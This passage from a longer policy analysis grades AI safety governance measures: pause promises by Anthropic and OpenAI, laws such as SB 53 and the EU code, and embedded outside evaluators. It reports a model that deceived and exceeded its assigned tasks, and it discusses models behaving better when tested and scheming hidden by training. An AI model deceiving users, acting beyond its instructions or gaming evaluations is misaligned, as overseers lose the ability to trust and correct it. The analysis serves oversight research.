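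Regulators could also demand proofs of safety, as they already demand rigorous certification for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one, so an inspector could verify the supplier's claims without repeating its work. The inspector would still have to judge the world model and check that the proof describes the installed system, but safety engineers already make similar judgements about other machinery. ARIA's cancelled funding round might have produced the first convincing examples in power or transport, and without them regulators may wait longer to ask for proofs.

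### The four answers and the grades

| Question | Proofs for critical infrastructure | Replacing general assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The operator that buys a controller, or its safety regulator. | Every frontier developer. |
| What do they gain or lose? | An operator can automate work that it would not otherwise trust to AI. It pays for a world model and a specification, while customers share the benefit of fewer failures. | A developer gives up its main product, or restricts it heavily. Most of the protection goes to the public. |
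| How many must act together? | One. | All developers of comparable agents, including those that offer models for download. |
| Who can check and enforce? | Safety regulators could check a proof, though they would need experts to judge its assumptions. | Nobody yet. No agreed specification covers a general assistant, and no test shows that a system has no goals. |

Proofs of safety for critical infrastructure get a B. An operator can require them on its own, but its customers bear most of the harm from a blackout, and an operator under pressure to save money could go back to ordinary testing. The grade would rise to an A if models and specifications became cheap enough for the savings from automation to cover their cost.

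Replacing general assistants with these systems gets a D. Developers would do it only if their rivals had to as well, and an inspector could not yet tell a system with a sound guarantee from one whose world model left out the danger. Scientist AI would probably get a B as a guardrail on existing agents, the same grade as misuse filters, if LawZero can build one that works.

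## Promises to pause if safeguards are not ready

Developers that keep building general-purpose agents can still promise to stop if a model becomes more dangerous than their safeguards can handle. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to stop regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI had given itself similar leeway, but in the summer and autumn of 2026 it paused some of its training and cancelled the release of a model.

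### How a conditional promise works

A conditional promise has four parts: a dangerous capability, a test for it, the safeguards it requires, and a halt if they are missing. Anthropic (2023) set out all four in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with numbered safety levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if, for example, it substantially raised the risk of someone using it to cause a catastrophe, which Anthropic defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic would then need security that criminals were unlikely to defeat, and it would not release the model until experts had tried to misuse it and found no risk of catastrophe.

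A model could also reach level 3 if it could act without human help. Anthropic planned to test this with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and set off the alarm if it passed half the tasks.

A model can become dangerous between tests, so Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. It aimed to set the warning threshold at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the threshold at one test would then be at about two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next, leaving time to stop.

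Anthropic promised to pause training if the alarm went off before the safeguards were ready, and to check whether the alarm was false. If it was real, the company would resume training only once the safeguards against theft and escape were in place. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock it down and consider deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

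### How Anthropic's promise changed

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the level its models had reached. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The company also said that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such risks. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe.

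By May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) again allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. One recommendation is that a company should be able to make strong arguments for safety before going further. Anthropic writes of its recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

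Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Thresholds were harder to recognise than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and political attention had turned to competitiveness and growth.
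- One company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND describes a level of security meant to stop the most capable states, and considers it "currently not possible".

These reasons rested on the argument that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

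The third reason for dropping the promise is weak, because the promise was made for the case in which Anthropic could not get its safeguards ready. The argument about races is better, since one company's pause may do little to reduce the total risk if other companies don't change course. But every company in a race can make the same argument, and Anthropic had rejected a version of it in 2023.

Anthropic had not reached a point at which the old policy required it to stop. It had met the level 3 requirements at what it calls reasonable cost, and it rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels. It also followed its own procedure, which lets the board approve changes. Even so, many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic probably broke no rule, but a promise offers little protection if the company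 can withdraw it just before it becomes hard to keep.

The company kept the part of its promise that had become easier to meet. It still commits to maintaining protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as its 2025 ones, whatever its rivals do. These protections include the filters whose computing overhead had fallen to about 1%.

Anthropic also promises to delay models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, in two situations that depend on its rivals. If it is clearly ahead in building such a model, it will delay as needed to contain the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it will delay its own until it can contain the risk at least as well as they do.

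This is a sensible strategy for an assurance game, but neither promise applies if several developers are close together and one is careless or secretive, which is probably the most likely case. Even if each of four rivals had an 80% chance of supplying convincing evidence, the chance that all four would do so is only about 41%. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know which situation it is in.

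In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should (Anthropic 2026, list of changes), though it would have that freedom without any policy.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

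OpenAI set four conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to another developer. It must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders would at least learn from the announcement that the standard had fallen. The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it looks, because once one dangerous model is available, a second may add little risk. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them, although the others would still keep somewhat stronger safeguards than that developer.

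| Policy | If safeguards are not ready | If a rival goes ahead without them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause training or delay release. | No change, except in an extreme emergency. |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Use temporary measures. If they are not enough, withdraw the model, delete it or pause training of stronger ones. | May lower the safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation. |
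| Anthropic, February 2026 | Delay if clearly ahead, or if all competitors have strong safeguards. | No promise to delay. If rivals' risks are a major reason to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Hold back release. At the Critical level, safeguards are needed during development too. | May adjust the requirements, under four conditions. |

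### Cheap to make, expensive to keep

While the dangerous capability is years away, a company loses almost nothing by promising to pause, and the benefits start at once. Researchers may prefer to work for a careful company, and governments may be more willing to let it regulate itself. Suppose the promise brings a company 2 in goodwill, with a 10% chance of a later pause that loses it 9, the same loss as adopting alone in the earlier example of four companies. The expected loss is 0.9, so the promise brings an expected net gain of 1.1.

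If the threshold is reached, the company already has the goodwill from its promise. It then compares the full 9 with what it would lose by breaking its word, plus its own share of the danger. Unless those two together exceed 9, a purely self-interested company will make the promise and then break it.

So far the loss appears to be small. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in November 2026, nine months after the revision, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest public share offering on record. Investors may even prefer a company that has not promised to stop. Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses asked his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew he would change his mind when he heard the Sirens,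 and companies would promise in advance to pause for the same reason.

The company that made the promise also judges whether the promise has been kept. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders approve or reject recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Company leaders can change the test or the list of required safeguards to avoid a pause without openly refusing one.

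Some of Anthropic's changes show how hard such decisions are to judge from outside. In May 2025, the month it first activated level 3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that level 3 security had to withstand. It argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users reaching an unprotected model, and that few employees could steal one. That reasoning is plausible, but the company didn't need anyone outside it to approve the change.

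A 2024 review found that Anthropic's tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not give confident predictions. The calculation meant to leave time to stop therefore relied on a number that nobody had measured. The review also found that one round of tests had finished three days late, and the next policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, and its reason for the longer interval was to avoid rushed tests. Independent evaluators inside the company could help outsiders judge whether such reasons are genuine.

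One company's retreat also makes it harder for others to keep their promises. AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that companies other than Anthropic had also retreated by July 2026.

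### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's conduct in the following months is evidence against the most pessimistic reading. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its upcoming Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

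OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later with stronger protections. The framework worked much as intended, with a warning, a partial halt and then more safeguards, but only 27 days passed between the warning and the release.

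Later that month, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in October, and OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

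No law required this decision. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A company that wanted only to appear cautious would be unlikely to cancel a major release weeks before launch.

However, conditions favoured delay. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other new models the week before, so customers already had something recent to buy. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, which raises b in the adoption condition. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to thezvi's *AI #195*. The August pause protected OpenAI's own systems as well as the public. These decisions show that a leading developer will accept weeks of delay for safety, but not whether it would accept a year's delay while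 a rival took its customers.

OpenAI seems to want more than voluntary restraint. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### The charge against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share offering, the Center for AI Safety (a non-profit research and advocacy group) and other critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

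Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, but also Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. People with such different aims probably agree more about Anthropic's reputation than about what it should have promised.

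Anthropic did weaken its pledges, as charged. But it is unfair to say it did so quietly in the February revision, which it announced in a long post admitting what had not worked. "Quietly" fits the 2025 footnote better.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), addresses the main accusation, though he did not present it as a reply. Amodei argues that a leading company can lead the others to act more responsibly. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely,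 "we would stop".

Anthropic's policy did influence others, as the similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggest. But a practice that attracts recruits is much easier for competitors to copy than one that costs them months of sales. Amodei's promise to stop also lacks most parts of the 2023 promise. It has no threshold or test and depends on what the company's leaders believe. Amodei now wants a law that requires risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development, which would bind his rivals as well.

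### What the law can enforce

The voluntary policies helped shape the first laws on the subject, including California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a developer that trains the largest models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and what it does when a model reaches them. The company must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

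The law makes it illegal for a company to ignore a promise to pause that is in its framework. But the company chooses its own thresholds, and it can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that covers their legal duties. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the same purpose, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires. TensorFeed describes the new document as the part that the law can hold OpenAI to.

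The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a pause. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and continue to develop or offer a model only if it stays within that limit. They send their safety framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, test models, fine a large company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order the company to restrict or withdraw a model. The company proposes the risk limit, but the AI Office can challenge it.

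The size of the penalties matters because a pause is expensive. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose $500 million for each month it delays a model. California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than the company would lose in two hours of delay. The largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, which equals the losses from three months of delay. If the company thought it had an even chance of escaping detection, the expected fine would equal only six weeks of losses. An order to withdraw the model could cost much more, so it is probably the stronger threat.

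A stricter law could set common thresholds and require any developer to halt unless it showed that its model was below them or that its safeguards were adequate. This would also make ambiguous test results less of an obstacle. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic already had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it.

### The four answers and the grades

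| Question | The promise alone | The promise backed by law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Each frontier developer. | Legislators, who would set common thresholds, and every frontier developer they can bind. |
| What do they gain or lose? | A developer gains goodwill when it makes the promise. If it has to pause, it loses sales and perhaps its lead. | A developer still loses time, but less business to rivals under the same rule. It avoids fines or an order to withdraw its model. |
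| How many must act together? | One, for a pause of a few weeks. | For a pause long enough to cost a company its lead, all developers of comparable models. |
| Who can check and enforce? | The company's own leaders and board. | California's attorney general and the European Commission, though today they mostly hold companies to limits that the companies chose. |

The promise alone gets a B. OpenAI has paused to its own disadvantage without a rule requiring it to, but nothing outside Anthropic could make Anthropic keep its promise if its leaders decided that doing so meant too great a sacrifice.

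The promise backed by law gets a C. A long pause will last only if rivals must stop at the same threshold. California and the EU already have bodies that could enforce a common threshold, but neither SB 53 nor the European code sets one.

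## Outside evaluators with inside access

A promise to pause is hard to trust when the company that made it also judges compliance. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices and use some of their internal systems. These embedded evaluators could raise q, the chance that someone detects a lapse, for almost every measure discussed so far. But the companies choose the evaluators, decide what they may see and can dismiss them.

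### What tests of a finished model miss

Outside testers usually receive a model shortly before its release, or buy access to it afterwards. They can find out what it can do and how easily its safeguards fail, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, lists three limits of such tests. A model can do damage while only the company's own staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model. Finally, a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

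Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on its contractors' platforms. Testing the public product could not have revealed this, but someone who could read the internal settings might have noticed.

Training can also hide a problem. If staff respond to worrying reasoning by adding better-sounding examples to the training data, the model may stop scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or only stop writing about it. An evaluator with a record of the fix and the version of the model saved before it would at least know what to look for. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that scheming is probably easier to detect during training than afterwards, but describes this as very uncertain.

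| What the evaluator can examine | What it may reveal |
|---|---|
| The finished model | Its abilities, and weaknesses in its safeguards |
| Versions saved during training | Bad behaviour that later training removed or hid |
| Training data and rewards | Whether training rewarded the behaviour, and whether one faulty data set or many small pressures caused it |
| Records of decisions | How staff responded to warning signs, and how often they trained a sign away |
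| Staff and internal messages | Problems that never reached a report, and places the evaluator had not thought to look |

Evaluators can examine training while it is still running, so their work need not delay a release. The main drawback for the developer is the risk to its secrets. It can keep large data sets on its own machines, but it cannot make an evaluator forget a training trick that fits into one sentence. Apollo Research also doubts that developers would gain much commercially, since they already look hard for the faults that hurt their products. Apollo has an interest in promoting such assessments because it hopes to carry them out itself, but admitting that the commercial gain may be small makes them harder to sell.

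### Anthropic's evaluators and OpenAI's pilot

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving an outside team ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that the company was following its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. This was the first step in a larger plan to slow AI development, and the only step Anthropic could take alone.

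Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In the United States, federal examiners work permanently at the largest banks. They are public employees, so a bank cannot choose or dismiss them, and their agencies can order it to change its practices. Anthropic's evaluators have similar access but cannot order the company to change its practices.

By 15 October, six METR employees had desks and company equipment at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from the company. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive findings. When Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment of its research, METR had the right to disclose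 this and to explain whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, before it had staff on site, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the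 company's early warning threshold.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, and named four organisations:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own safeguards.
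- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

These are useful subjects, but the access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore learn least about internal use, even though its dangers are one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company.

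Conversations with staff are restricted too. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

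Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms from Apollo. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That right makes the pilot considerably more useful, because a company that refuses too often will look as if it has something to hide.

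Caution is reasonable in a pilot, and no law required OpenAI to run one. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under a White House agreement, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger promise.

### An accord without penalties

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed that agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish for frontier models:

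1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

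The fourth layer matters because it lets the evaluator report to someone other than the managers whose work is under review. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. The accord's reported terms set no minimum for what an outside evaluator must see, so companies could adopt outside evaluation in name only.

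A public report of a lapse can hurt a company even without a fine. In the earlier example of four companies, a measure reduced risk and brought each adopter 2 in private benefit, but cost it 3 if all its rivals adopted or 9 if none did. Suppose a company caught not adopting loses 2 from public embarrassment. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the expected penalty is only 0.4, and nobody adopts. If evaluators catch every lapse, the expected penalty is 2, and each company will adopt if it is confident enough that the others will. A company would adopt alone only if the penalty exceeded 7. Good evaluators could therefore strengthen a voluntary accord, but probably not enough to hold a company to its most expensive commitments.

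Other federal measures were no stronger. An executive order of June 2026 left testing before release voluntary. On the day of the accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews mandatory. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. According to the accord, its measures might eventually become law. But a voluntary standard can give opponents of a law a reason to wait, as the blade guard did for table saws.

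Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed something in between, a standards body modelled on self-regulation in finance. Most American brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that its members pay for. It can fine or expel them, and a government agency oversees it and approves its rules. Such a body for AI could hire specialists and update its tests faster than a legislature, but it would need the same government backing. The chemical industry's Responsible Care lacked this backing, which the American nuclear industry's inspection scheme has.

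### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, so it matters what happens to employees who talk to them. On 9 October, ten days after the accord, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a 2025 paper on which they were the first two authors, Korbak and Balesni had asked developers to keep models' reasoning readable.

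The Associated Press (October 2026) reported both accounts in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

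Both accounts may be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it more than company policy allows. A company can also enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. An outsider would need to see the messages and the rules that applied at the time to decide between the two accounts.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in such rules. A company that could not punish leaks would let far fewer outsiders in, so evaluators have good reason to want it to feel secure. But whoever is right, employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with METR will probably say less to the next evaluator, especially if the boundary is unclear. OpenAI's pilot, announced five weeks later, makes the boundary clearer by listing approved staff in advance. However, an employee who knows about a problem and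 is not on the list must now raise it with an evaluator who has to inform the company.

A better arrangement would state in writing what employees may tell an evaluator and protect them from being fired for sharing it. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities or to suitable people within the company, but it does not name outside evaluators as recipients of such reports. Adding them would be a small change to the law.

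### Who pays, who chooses and who can dismiss

Other industries offer good evidence that payment affects what auditors find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared these auditors' reports with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% actually did.

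The researchers then changed the system for a random group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

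A change in the bond market comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays the evaluator. In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's.

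Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. But Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly and that is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a shared fund or from government, but neither kind of funding exists yet for this purpose. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

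Accenture could survive without Anthropic's fees, but its size only weakly protects its independence. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Andersen still approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the company. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, but it does accept computing, equipment and a place to work. METR acknowledges that the companies it assesses have given it access to their models and free use of them. Both evaluators need permission to do further assessments. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while the terms of the next assessment are still open. Goodfire's position may be even harder, because OpenAI reportedly considered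 buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined.

Who chooses the evaluator matters as much as who pays. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of three evaluators has an independent 70% chance of finding it. An evaluator chosen at random would miss it 30% of the time. A company that could hire all three and publish only the most favourable report would get a clean one about 66% of the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. It also recommends waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and a body to supervise auditors. That body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up after Enron's collapse to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

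An American listed company that drops its auditor must announce this within four business days, and the auditor can state publicly whether it agrees with the company's explanation. At present, an AI company can let its agreement with an evaluator expire without announcing it. A similar disclosure rule for AI evaluators would cost almost nothing and would make it harder to remove one quietly.

None of the published arrangements appears to let an evaluator stop a release. Transluce can take a disagreement over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but it cannot overrule them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence a company's decisions. Financial auditors cannot close a company, but they can refuse to approve its accounts, and a listed company needs that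 approval. An equivalent law for AI could forbid a release until an evaluator had approved the developer's safety case.

That power would also give companies a much stronger reason to want a lenient evaluator. Giving the final decision to a regulator who receives the evaluator's full report, or preventing companies from choosing their evaluators, would therefore be safer. The problem of companies paying their evaluators is easier to fix. National banks pay compulsory fees to fund the federal agency that supervises them, so a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes what an examiner wrote.

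### What a law could require today

Amodei included both auditing and embedded evaluators in the outline for legislation he published in November. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which offer a way to decide how much such a law could demand. The first matches the best current practice. The second would give auditors more confidential information and make them rely less on what the company tells them, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

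Under a law passed now, evaluators would therefore still have to trust some of what companies showed them. But the law could fix much of what is wrong with the voluntary arrangements by guaranteeing a minimum level of access to training records and staff, removing companies' control over evaluators' pay, and protecting employees who speak to evaluators. None of these measures requires new science. Finding enough qualified evaluators may be harder, because they need much the same skills as the researchers AI companies are competing to hire.

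Without common terms, the most open company is also at a disadvantage. METR could publish its doubts about Anthropic's warning threshold because Anthropic had shown it the relevant material. A rival that allowed only a narrow inspection would have fewer faults to explain, and customers or investors might mistake this for better safety, so every company has a reason to offer the least access it can defend.

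### The four answers and the grades

| Question | Voluntary evaluators | Mandatory evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Each frontier developer, and evaluators willing to accept its terms. | A legislature that sets minimum terms, and every frontier developer it can bind. |
| What do they gain or lose? | A developer gains credibility and may learn of problems early. It risks its secrets and some embarrassing findings. | A developer bears similar risks, but its rivals face the same scrutiny. It can no longer choose the most convenient terms. |
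| How many must act together? | One. | All developers of comparable models, so that the most open company does not look the worst. |
| Who can check and enforce? | Evaluators can disclose what they were not allowed to see or publish. Nobody can make a company renew an agreement. | A regulator could check evaluators' access, fees and independence, as regulators already do in finance. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents and test models. |

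Voluntary outside evaluation gets a B. Anthropic brought in evaluators without waiting for its rivals and let METR publish criticism, but it could end the arrangement, and the White House accord includes no penalty for doing so.

The proposal to require outside evaluators gets a C. Existing regulators could enforce minimum terms for access, payment and independence, although they would need more technical staff. Until a legislature sets those terms, each company will decide how much access evaluators get.

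## Limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow

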